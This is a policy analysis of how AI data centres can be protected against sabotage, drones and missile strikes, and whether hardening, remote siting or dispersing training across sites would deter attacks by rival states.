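Separate military data centres are expensive because armed forces need much more computing in a war than in peacetime. Suppose, for illustration, that a military normally uses 100 MW of AI computing but would need 500 MW in a crisis. With a shared cloud, it could rent the extra 400 MW when needed. With its own sites, it would have to build that capacity in advance and leave most of it idle. This would cost about $15 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, which shows why governments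 prefer to rent. Israel has also argued that commercial providers offer advanced chips and storage that it could not get from state-owned data centres alone.

Attacks on dedicated military data centres are also easier to justify. Companies keep many of these sites' locations secret for that reason, but an enemy that doesn't know where the military work is done may suspect that any large data centre hosts it. A government could publish the locations to protect civilian sites, but this would also tell its enemy where to attack.

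Separating military from civilian computing would protect civilians best in a war between states that care about the law or want support from countries that do. It would not have helped much against Iran, which threatened even a bank and a car maker. It also works better for running models than for training them, because a developer can serve soldiers from a separate building but usually trains one general-purpose model for all its customers. A rival that feared that model would still want to attack the campus where the developer was training it, even if no soldier had ever used the machines there.

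## How far can data centres be protected?

Owners can protect a data centre fairly well against intruders and small drones, and this costs little compared with the chips inside. Missiles are much harder to defend against, because only armed forces may operate the weapons that stop them and no country has enough of these to cover every large site. An underground site would be much harder to destroy, but it takes years to build, and a rival watching the work might attack before the owner finished it.

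The table covers the United States. Its cost figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for a one-gigawatt campus, which costs about $38 billion to build.

| Threat | What present security covers | Extra protection and its cost | Who may provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders and insiders | Fences, guards, cameras, locked halls; staff checks vary | Stricter vetting and expert reviews: millions | The owner |
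| Small drones and attacks on the power supply | Almost nothing against drones; generators for short power cuts | Nets, concrete screens, spare equipment: tens of millions or more | The owner, but only public agencies may jam or shoot |
| Long-range drones | Nothing on site | Guns, interceptor drones, short-range missiles: up to hundreds of millions | The armed forces |
| Missiles | Nothing on site | An air defence battery: about $1.1 billion. Building underground: perhaps $24–48 billion | The armed forces; the owner can build underground |

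### Guarding sites and vetting staff

Security varies from site to site because the industry has no common standard. Operators mostly follow the terms in their customers' contracts, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI and national security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers. They found that the same site could have strict rules against some threats and be careless about others.

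Guards can stop strangers more easily than they can stop employees. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. The figure seems to come from research on stolen data, so it is weak evidence about sabotage. No federal rule requires background checks for people who work in AI data centres unless the site hosts federal systems.

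Owners can vet their own staff, but thousands of people from many firms help to build a large campus, and checking them all takes time. By Carnegie's figures, checks that delayed a 100 MW site by one month would postpone nearly $200 million in revenue, probably far more than the checks themselves would cost. Vetting researchers is more contentious. Harris and Harris worry that Beijing can pressure Chinese nationals in American AI companies through their families, but these researchers are a large part of the workforce, and excluding them would slow the companies.

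Equipment can also carry hidden faults or surveillance devices. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed part. No American company could do that soon, since China makes many of the components. Owners can inspect deliveries and buy from several suppliers, which makes sabotage harder but not impossible.

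### The $20,000 attack

The best-known claim about weak security, from the same Gladstone report, is that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Harris and Harris removed the details of the method before publication.

The claim rests on two people's estimates. A former special forces operator said that destroying a key component would cost under $20,000, provided the attacker had the necessary parts. The data centre's head of security estimated how long repairs would take: "A year? Six months at least." Nobody tested either figure, and outsiders can't check them because of the redactions. The $20,000 figure also seems to leave out the people, training and planning behind such an attack. Harris and Harris also say that simple, inexpensive additions to the site would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

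The repair time is at least plausible, since the damaged Amazon sites in the Gulf stayed closed for longer, though partly because of the war. However, Epoch AI's estimate of building costs implies that $2 billion buys only about 50 MW, a twentieth of the New Carlisle campus. Losing a site of that size would hurt its owner but barely slow a national AI project.

A great power deciding whether to sabotage American AI would hardly care whether the attack cost $20,000 or $20 million, because the expected loss from retaliation would be so much larger. The low cost matters more when the attacker is a terrorist group or a state that expects to escape blame. Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible. They want sites to be secure enough that an attacker leaves evidence of its identity, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate.

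### Small drones and the power supply

Small drones can fly over fences and may reach sites deep inside a country. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit bombers at Russian air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. Analysts told EnterpriseAM that nets and jamming equipment are among the cheaper defences. Nets work only against small, slow aircraft, and jamming fails against drones that don't depend on a radio link.

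American law leaves data centre owners with few active defences. It treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down is generally a federal crime, and private jamming breaks communications law. Congress has exempted several federal departments, and in December 2025 it extended counter-drone powers to trained state and local police. A data centre's guards can watch for drones and put up nets, but they must call authorised officers to jam a drone or shoot it down. This works poorly for a remote campus, where the nearest trained officer could be an hour away.

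Britain also forbids private jamming. Its government announced in October 2025 that soldiers would be able to shoot down drones near military bases, but this does not help commercial data centres. European Union countries each make their own rules and generally reserve such powers for the police and armed forces. This caution is reasonable because jamming can disrupt aircraft and phones, and a falling drone can kill someone.

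An attacker might also target the electricity supply outside a data centre's fence. In 2013 unknown attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. The utility rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million. Regulators then required utilities to assess and protect their most important substations. Nobody has been convicted of the attack, so the threat of punishment probably did little to deter further attacks.

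### Spare equipment and faster repair

Large transformers are slow to replace because few factories make them. Delivery times have risen from under a year to more than four years in some cases, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, though the article elsewhere gives a figure of more than two years. It counts only two American plants that can make the largest units that important data centres need. It proposes a national reserve of grid equipment and priority deliveries for the data centres that matter most to the economy and the armed forces.

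Spares can be a good investment even if an attack is unlikely. If a year's outage at a 100 MW site costs about as much as a year's delay in building one (about $550 million on the Carnegie figures), a $10 million spare pays for itself when the chance that it will prevent such an outage is above 2 percent. Owners have been reluctant to store equipment because, during the shortage, a transformer kept in a warehouse could instead be powering a new building and earning money. A shared reserve would reduce this problem, and American utilities already run schemes for sharing spare transformers.

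Ukraine has built concrete shelters around transformers, which protect much better against drones and debris than against a direct hit by a large missile. The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling for its AI campus, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

Unlike better defences, faster repair helps whichever weapon caused the damage. But it can't replace destroyed chips. Servers and networking make up about two thirds of a site's capital cost, and no company keeps a second set of accelerators in storage. Spares would therefore shorten an outage mainly when an attack damaged power or cooling but left the servers intact.

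### Long-range drones

Iran's long-range attack drones cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. A defender that relied on Patriots would soon run short of missiles. Ukraine has found a better defence in guns and small interceptor drones, some of which cost only a few thousand dollars.

In the first days of the war, the UAE's defences stopped about 94 percent of drones, which is good by military standards. At that rate, an average of three drones out of 50 would get through. To have an even chance of stopping all 50, the defender would need to shoot down 98.6 percent of them. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE over the whole war. A few hits can close a smaller site for months,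 though they would not destroy a gigawatt campus.

Three people told Reuters that designers were adding drone and missile interceptors, along with jammers, to the plans for the UAE's AI campus. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and G42 have announced plans to harden their sites. These defences add expense to a business that investors already consider riskier than before. Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that the economics of building in the Gulf now look "much more challenging, or at least more uncertain."

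### Missiles and the shortage of interceptors

A new Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion, around 3 percent of the price of the New Carlisle campus, so money would not be the main obstacle to defending a few American sites. The US Army has about 15 Patriot battalions, usually with four batteries each, for all its commitments worldwide. Giving a battery to each of the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks would take more batteries than the army owns.

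Interceptors are scarce too. During the 12-day war of June 2025, American forces reportedly fired more than 100 THAAD missiles, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. That was perhaps a quarter of the stock, and more than the 96 that Lockheed Martin was making each year. In January 2026 the company agreed to raise production to 400 a year over seven years, and to increase output of the newest Patriot missile from 600 to 2,000 a year. The Pentagon does not publish its remaining stocks, but they have probably fallen further, because the war with Iran that began in February 2026 lasted longer than the 2025 war and spread to more countries. In a war with China, commanders would want the missiles to protect air bases, ships and allied cities before data centres.

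*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, claims that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. This is slightly too strong, because Ukraine has used Patriots to shoot down Russian Kinzhal missiles, which Russia describes as hypersonic. But a Patriot battery protects a small area and can run out of missiles, and the 44 American interceptors for long-range missiles are meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. The claim is roughly true for a determined Russian or Chinese attack on many sites. The planned Golden Dome missile shield could change this, but most of it does not yet exist.

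### Remote sites

Companies are already building data centres farther from cities, as the MAIM paper recommends, but they are doing so to be near power plants and to avoid straining city grids. About half of American data centres were in northern Virginia, northern California and Dallas in April 2024, but new training sites are going up in places such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, according to Lee (2025) in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*.

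A remote campus would expose fewer civilians to an attack, but it might also make one more likely. If a strike killed nobody outside the site, the attacker could expect milder retaliation. In the earlier example, reducing r, the expected loss from retaliation, from 10 to 8 lowers the chance of success the attacker needs from 60 to 50 percent. That would make the threat of sabotage more believable, which the MAIM paper supports, but it would also put the owner's data centre at greater risk.

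Distance from military sites is a clearer benefit. Stargate UAE is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war, Reuters reported. The base may bring stronger air defences, but it also makes the data centre more likely to be hit by a stray missile or mistaken for a military target.

### Building underground

The MAIM paper estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. It cites no source, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

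A typical American site takes 24 months from approval to running chips. Some of that time goes on grid connections and equipment orders, which tunnelling need not slow down. If half of the 24 months is construction, and tunnelling makes construction take three to five times as long, the total is four to six years, or two to four years longer than usual. If everything took three to five times as long, the total would be six to ten years.

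Even that delay would matter at current rates of growth, because the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. An underground site that took two extra years to build would need a design about five times as large to match the largest above-ground site when it opened, and one that took four extra years would need a design 28 times as large. With a four-year delay, a company that would otherwise build one gigawatt would have to build 28, roughly what Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need in late 2027. Growth will surely slow before then. If the record doubled only every two years, the underground site would need to be two to four times as large, which would be difficult but conceivable.

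The paper also warns that a tenfold expansion of an underground site would be prohibitively difficult. Replacing old chips with newer ones helps a little, because it provides more computing from the same power. Epoch AI's trends imply a gain of about 40 percent a year, or fourfold over four years, but the largest sites above ground would grow much faster.

If spending on land, buildings and utilities rose in proportion to construction time and server costs stayed the same, a gigawatt of capacity would cost $62 billion to $86 billion instead of $38 billion. A five-gigawatt campus would cost $310 billion to $430 billion, which is consistent with the paper's estimate of several hundred billion dollars. A government could afford this if it thought its survival was at stake, but a private company would have trouble justifying the expense to its shareholders.

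Hardened data centres already exist on a smaller scale. The Swedish company Bahnhof runs one in a former civil defence bunker in Stockholm, and Iron Mountain has one in an old limestone mine in Pennsylvania. In China, Tencent has put servers in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou. The closest precedent for AI is the Lefdal Mine in Norway, which opened as a data centre in 2017 and houses a national supercomputer. Its operator advertises room for about 200 MW, cooled with water from a fjord. That is a fifth of New Carlisle's power, in a mine that already existed. None of these sites is known to have trained a frontier model.

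These examples suggest that a small underground site is practical, even if a gigawatt one is not. UAE officials are considering mountain sites for their most sensitive data, such as military data. An AI developer could bury copies of its model weights and enough chips to run them, while leaving most of its training above ground. This would make the developer's most valuable work much harder to destroy, though it would not protect a training run.

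Building inside a mountain does not give complete protection either. In 2025 the United States bombed Iran's underground plant at Fordow with its heaviest conventional bombs, which few if any other countries can match. Building underground would therefore probably protect an American project from China better than it would protect a Chinese project from the United States. It does little against insiders and hackers, as the MAIM paper points out, and the site would still depend on electricity and cooling from outside.

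### Who is responsible, and who pays?

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a federal agency that coordinates its security. Data centres have no sector of their own and are split between information technology, communications and the industries they serve, so no single agency is in charge of protecting them. The American Security Project wants to make AI data centres the seventeenth sector. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the Washington advocacy group ARI, proposes a broader AI sector that would include chipmakers and model developers.

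The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for a new sector: its members share a common function, disrupting them would do grave harm to the country, existing rules leave the risks poorly managed, and closer coordination would help. AI data centres probably pass the second test already. The third is more debatable, because better enforcement of existing rules might be enough. Creating a new sector would not oblige anyone to improve physical security, so ARI also asks Congress to let the government set minimum security standards.

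Britain classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators closer government support in emergencies but creates no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, requires operators of most data centres of at least 1 MW to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive already puts similar duties on data centre companies, including protecting the physical surroundings of their systems. A second EU directive, on the resilience of critical services, lists data centres but exempts them from its main duties because NIS2 covers them. None of these measures requires a company to withstand a military attack.

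American sites abroad are in a weaker position. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines the US government's obligations towards privately owned AI infrastructure in another country, or who is liable if an attack disrupts it. The host government controls the airspace and decides which sites get air defences first. A company can negotiate for protection before it builds, but will have little influence once a war has started.

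Insurance covers only part of the risk, because ordinary property policies exclude war. Under a programme that runs until the end of 2027, the US government shares insurers' losses from terrorism, but generally not from acts of a declared war. Specialist insurers sell cover against war on land, though the price rises once the fighting is close, as it has in the Gulf. It can also be unclear whether an exclusion for war applies. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck had to go to court to make its insurers pay, and it won an appeal in 2023. The same year, the Lloyd's of London insurance market began requiring cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. A company that would lose its payout if an attack were judged an act of war has a financial reason to avoid finding out who did it, which would weaken deterrence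 by punishment.

The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $2 billion in extra spending on cyber and physical defences for data centres by 2030. The estimate relies on a cost guide from a commercial property adviser. The sum is less than the price of two Patriot batteries, so it might pay for guards, nets and better software, but it can't cover much air defence.

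Companies should pay for ordinary security, since they lose money when a site closes. A foreign attack on a frontier campus could also harm the whole country, and an owner has no commercial reason to spend enough to prevent that wider harm. This is the best argument for public money, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute proposes giving the most important clusters defences comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases. However, taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, which might then build in more dangerous places. A government could limit this by paying only for sites it had agreed to protect before construction.

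### Does protection deter an attack or provoke one?

The strike condition shows how different measures could change an attacker's decision. In the earlier example, the chance of success (q) is 0.8, the delay (D) is two years and each year of delay is worth 10, so the attacker gains 4 after costs. The new values in the table are invented.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|
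| None | None | 4 |
| Underground building | q falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | −2 |
| Spares and faster repair | D falls from 2 to 1.4 years | −0.8 |
| Better evidence of who attacked | r rises from 10 to 15 | −1 |
| Remote siting | r falls from 10 to 8 | 6 |

Reducing the delay an attack causes by 30 percent has the same effect as reducing its chance of success by 30 percent. Spare equipment could therefore deter an attack on a site's power supply as well as a fairly good air defence would, and would probably cost much less.

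Guarding and vetting matter most against covert sabotage. In the earlier example of a covert cyberattack, the attacker had a 70 percent chance of causing a six-month delay, for an expected net gain of 0.5. If better security cut that chance to 50 percent, the attacker would expect to lose 0.5. It might then give up or consider bombing instead. The MAIM paper recommends that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks so that they don't have to use force. By that reasoning, a project that was secure against hackers but not against missiles could be the most dangerous kind. But a government that chose sabotage because it feared nuclear war would still have that reason not to bomb if the sabotage failed.

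The MAIM paper's main objection to hardening data centres is based on a Cold War argument about missile defence. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might risk a nuclear first strike, because it could survive the weakened retaliation. Its opponent would then have reason to attack before the defences were ready. The superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The paper calls for a similar understanding that states will not fortify massive data centres, and it warns that even rumours of such work could alarm a rival.

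In the Gladstone report, Harris and Harris call for a highly secure American superintelligence project, closely linked to operations that disrupt similar projects in other countries. Chinese officials reading this might be alarmed, because they would have trouble seeing the project's security measures as purely defensive.

The earlier example of a planned hardening programme also supports the warning. Striking at once is worth 4 to the attacker, and waiting a year is worth 15q − 6, where q is the chance of success after that year's hardening. The attacker prefers to wait only if q is above about 67 percent. But to deter a strike on a project of average danger, the owner must push q below 60 percent. In this example, any one-year programme strong enough to deter the attacker later would also tempt it to strike early.

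The temptation to attack before protection is in place depends on the work taking about a year. An owner can put up nets or hire guards within weeks, before a rival could plan a strike. An underground campus would take four years or more, so the rival would have little reason to hurry at first. It could watch the project for most of that time and still attack before the owner finished, though the danger would grow as the opening approached. The MAIM paper's claim that underground building is very slow therefore weakens its warning about an early attack.

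The comparison with missile defence is also questionable. During the Cold War, many strategists thought it dangerous to defend cities but reassuring to harden missile silos, because a country with protected silos could wait out a false alarm. If two countries have similar AI and both protect it, neither needs to fear losing it in a surprise attack. Hardening is more threatening when it protects one country's attempt to get far ahead, and a rival may be unable to tell the two situations apart.

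The historical evidence on this point is weak. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built missile defences, and nobody attacked it to stop the work. Russia and China instead developed new weapons that could get past the defences. But the American system was too small to stop a Russian attack, so neither country faced the kind of threat that the MAIM paper describes.

The objection to fortification does not justify leaving data centres unguarded. Terrorists, criminals and states like Iran could attack an unprotected site, as could a great power trying to prevent a rival's superintelligence. Nets, vetting and spare transformers would stop or limit many attacks by the weaker attackers, but would not save a campus from a large Chinese or American missile strike. A government that accepted the whole MAIM argument could still pay for these measures while choosing not to put its most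 advanced project inside a mountain.

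## Would dispersal make an attack less tempting?

Dispersal means spreading compute over more sites, regions or countries. It protects stored data very well and services that run finished models nearly as well, because a copy elsewhere can take over. Training is harder to spread, though engineers made rapid progress on this in 2025 and 2026. A developer that trained across many sites would be a much less attractive target than one that relied on a single campus. However, sites in allied countries may attract smaller attacks, and spreading data centres does not protect the supply of chips from Taiwan.

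### Stored data and services

Cloud companies already disperse data on a small scale. Each AWS region has at least three availability zones within 100 km of one another, according to the Associated Press report published by WTOP. The zones are close together so that a service can write the same record in two of them almost at once and lose little or nothing if one fails.

Suppose each of three zones is down 1 percent of the time and failures are independent. The chance that at least two are down at once is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. That is less than three hours a year, compared with 88 hours for a single zone.

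Assuming that zones fail independently is reasonable for burst pipes and broken transformers, but not when an attacker aims at several zones. If attacks put two zones out of action together 1 percent of the time, the risk of losing both at once is over 30 times the calculated figure. Zones within 100 km of one another are also within range of the same drones, as Amazon's customers in the UAE found in March 2026.

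A copy in a distant region would survive such an attack. Customers have to pay for the second copy, and they may lose the last few seconds or minutes of changes because distant copies usually lag behind. Having no distant copy can be much worse. A fire at an OVHcloud data centre in France took about 3.6 million websites offline in 2021 (Rough, 2025, *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*).

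Some laws also require data to stay in the country. Ukraine had such a rule for many government records until its parliament relaxed it in February 2022, about a week before the Russian invasion. Officials then copied important state registers to Amazon and Microsoft data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft later reported that Russian missiles had hit a government data centre early in the war. The government kept its digital services running despite the strike.

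Ukraine had two advantages that an AI developer might lack. Its records were small enough to carry abroad, and many of the host countries belonged to NATO, which Russia did not want to fight. A developer could do the same with a finished model, but it could not move the hundreds of thousands of chips it needs to train the next one.

### Running finished models

A developer can run a model across several sites by putting a copy of its weights at each one and sending users' requests to whichever site has room. If an attack destroys one site, the others can continue, but they need spare capacity to serve everyone. With n equal sites, a developer that wants full service after losing one must build n/(n − 1) times the capacity it normally uses.

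The more sites a service is spread across, the less it needs to spend on spare capacity to cover the loss of one. A service that needs 1 GW would require 50 percent extra capacity with three sites, which would cost about $19 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. With ten sites it would require 11 percent extra, or $4.2 billion, and with 20 sites 5 percent, or $2 billion. But each copy of the weights gives spies another place to steal them from.

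### What has to pass between training sites

The simplest way to train one model at several sites is called data parallelism. It repeats four steps:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and takes a different share of the next batch of training data.
2. Each site calculates a gradient, which is a list of small changes, one for each of the model's parameters, that would improve its performance on that data.
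3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the averaged changes, so that all the copies are identical again.

The gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so large models need fast links between sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters, far smaller than any frontier model.

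Its hypothetical training run uses 10 GW of power, about ten times as much as the largest campus operating in late 2026. The run divides the computation among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near an existing gas power plant, and 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre connects them. The model has 72 trillion parameters. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, so the sites must exchange gradients within a quarter of a second to keep the slowdown below 5 percent.

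Distance adds little delay, since light crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is a harder problem, because neighbouring sites would need a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Still, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1 percent of what it would cost to build the data centres. At worst, a 100-day training run would take five days longer.

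### How to send less data

A developer without such a network has to reduce the traffic. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains alone for many steps before it compares results with the others. The shared model then changes by the rule

new model = old model − α × average of (old model − each site's model)

Here α sets the size of the change. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. DeepMind found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

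Other methods shrink or reschedule each exchange. Sites can round their numbers so each takes 4 bits instead of 32. They can send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. They can send the model piece by piece in the background while the chips keep working.

Spreading a training run over several sites can make the model worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites tests in which going from one DiLoCo site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, a run over 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a run at one site, and a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

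Long gaps between exchanges can be especially harmful to the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on very slow links. When the sites exchanged results every 100 steps, their chips spent 36 percent of the time on useful work. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised this to 85 percent, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2.

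Changes in how companies train models also favour dispersal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. Generating these attempts is much like the computing work of serving users, and a site can do it even if its copy of the model is a few updates out of date. The company Prime Intellect trained one model this way with help from more than 800 machines, and the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

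### The largest demonstrations

The table compares the main public tests.

| Test | Sites | Distance | Model size | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 2 | About 1,000 km | 340 billion parameters | Under 4% of training speed |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Up to 20 participants at a time | Not published | 72 billion | About 5.5% of the time spent on communication |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 4 US regions | Not published | 12 billion | Not published for this run |

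Nvidia trained a model on 3,072 of its own chips, half in Chicago and half in northern Virginia, and the two locations exchanged gradients at every step. This is the best evidence that distance alone does not rule out fast training. But the test was tiny compared with the largest campuses, which hold the equivalent of more than 800,000 H100 chips.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who earned rewards for contributing computing power and could join or leave at any time. Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The model scored about as well as a Meta model of similar size from 2023. The run used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, by the usual estimate of six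 operations per parameter per token.

The Google DeepMind test is the most relevant to attacks because its method lets training continue after a site fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links between the four regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In separate tests, the team removed whole groups of chips. The rest kept training, and the missing groups rejoined once restored.

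The method works because a central program combines whatever updates have arrived instead of waiting for every group. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. Split into eight groups, the system did 88 percent of the useful work it would have done without failures, compared with 58 percent for a single group that could shrink when chips failed. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

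Those simulated failures affected random chips, which later came back into service. An attack could disable a whole site for months, or several sites on the same day. Training would probably continue more slowly on the remaining sites, but nobody has publicly tested this with a frontier model.

Leading companies already spread some of their training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Microsoft plans to connect large AI sites in different regions. They do this mainly because five gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt and to connect several for projects above 10 GW. If so, companies will gain some protection against attack as a by-product.

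### At home, among allies or in orbit

A government that wants more dispersal than companies would choose has to decide where the extra sites should go.

| Location | Cost | Delay | Exposure | Legal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | Links add less than 1% to construction | About 24 months per site | Any attack is on the American homeland | One national government |
| Allied countries | Chips cost about the same; slower construction reduces returns | 34 months in Britain, 42 in Germany | Varies with the neighbours; relies partly on undersea cables | The host can tax, regulate or restrict the site |
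| Orbit | Far higher at present | Unknown for anything as large as a campus | Few states can attack satellites, but satellites are hard to hide | The state that registers the satellite |

Dispersal within the United States is the simplest option. A small site may also get electricity sooner, because American grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for 200 MW or more, according to Epoch AI.

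Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for building data centres in allied countries. They cite Canada's hydroelectric power, northern Europe's cool climate and Australia's sunshine, and say a network of sites in several countries would be more resilient. The main drawback is delay. By their figures, the ten extra months that a 100 MW site takes in Britain would reduce its lifetime value by roughly $450 million, or 4 to 5 percent.

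Companies may not give enough weight to the danger of war when they choose which allied country to build in. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a long Gulf war that delayed construction by a year, raised building costs by a fifth and added an annual insurance charge of 1 percent of the investment. Even then, modelled returns in the UAE were only about 7.8 percent below those in the United States. Actual insurance cost more than the model assumed for a time. By one estimate they cite, the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured.

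Training across an ocean would need the traffic-saving methods. If they cut traffic a hundredfold in Epoch AI's hypothetical run, each link would carry 60 terabits per second, just under a third of MAREA's capacity. That would be possible in principle, but the run would depend on cables that ships can damage. Rough describes several suspicious cable breaks in the Baltic Sea and near Taiwan, and notes that repairs after a 2006 earthquake off Taiwan took 49 days. Each site could still serve local users with its own copy of a finished model while the cables were down.

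A host government could also restrict access to the site during a crisis or demand a share of the computing power, even if an American company owned the chips. This may be why Rough wants the United States to spread its computing over many places but keep its most important government work on American soil. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) also urge governments to prioritise geographic dispersion.

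Orbital data centres would run on sunlight, so they would avoid the shortage of grid power. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025, and Google announced that month that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. The solar arrays of the International Space Station supply about as much power on average as one modern AI rack uses. Supplying a gigawatt would take roughly 10,000 times as much solar capacity, along with huge radiators to release the heat.

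Satellites would be out of reach of drones and most missiles. But the United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests, and an attack in orbit would kill nobody directly. A rival might therefore expect milder retaliation than for bombing a data centre in Indiana. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it, so legal control would be clearer than for a data centre in an allied country.

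### How many sites an attacker must reach

Suppose a project spreads its compute evenly across its sites and an attacker wants to destroy 90 percent of it. The table shows how many sites the attacker must destroy, and how much compute the project would lose if the attacker could destroy only ten. For the last column, the attacker strikes every site once, with an independent 80 percent chance of success at each.

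| Equal sites | Sites to destroy for 90% | Loss if the attacker can destroy ten | Chance of destroying at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 9 | 100% | 38% |
| 20 | 18 | 50% | 21% |
| 100 | 90 | 10% | Under 1% |

In the earlier example of the strike condition, an attack on one campus had an 80 percent chance of causing a two-year delay, and the attacker's expected benefit was 16, or 4 after costs of 12. With 20 sites, the chance of success falls to 21 percent and the expected benefit to about 4. The attacker would lose about 8, even if attacking 20 sites cost no more than attacking one.

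That result assumes the attacker gains nothing unless it destroys at least 90 percent of the compute. If the delay were proportional to the damage, dispersal would not reduce the expected delay, because an attack on every site would still destroy 80 percent of the compute on average. Dispersal could then deter only by raising the cost of the attack. With 20 sites and r still at 10, the attack stops being worthwhile once each site costs the attacker more than 0.3 to strike. That is a low threshold for missiles or bombers, given that a strike on the single campus cost 2.

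Dispersal may make a successful cyberattack difficult, but if 20 sites all run the same software, an attacker might disrupt many of them with little more effort than it takes to disrupt one. Dispersal protects much better against bombs than against a fault that every site shares.

Dispersal would also help individual developers more than the United States as a whole. The country's compute is already spread over so many sites that a quick strike could hardly destroy 90 percent of it. But an attacker that feared one project might need to hit only the campus where that project trained its models. If the developer trained across ten equal sites instead, it would lose only a tenth of its compute when one was destroyed. The links between sites would also make it easier to pool surviving chips after a larger attack.

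### Wider wars and more sites to protect

Spreading compute among allies could make a disabling attack less likely but a small one more likely. An attacker that wanted to destroy most of a dispersed project would have to strike several countries and might then have to fight all of them, which would raise its expected loss from retaliation. But an attacker that only wanted to send a warning could reduce that loss by striking the ally least likely to respond.

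A small attack could still start a large war. NATO members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, so a strike on an American company's site in Finland could draw more than 30 countries into the conflict. Allies outside such a pact would have less protection, and might want a firm American promise of defence before agreeing to host a site.

A dispersed project is also more expensive to guard. Putting a Patriot battery at each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's example would cost about $25 billion, 60 times as much as the fibre network. A government that disperses its compute would do better to accept that it may lose some sites and spend the money on spare capacity. It would still need guards and vetted staff at every site.

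Dispersal may be less provocative than building underground. Companies have commercial reasons to draw electricity in several places, so a rival has less cause to see a second or third site as preparation for war. Each new site also reduces the project's dependence on the others as soon as it opens, whereas a half-finished tunnel provides no protection. A rival that expected to lose its chance of stopping the project could still be tempted to strike early, especially if the developer was about to connect several finished sites.

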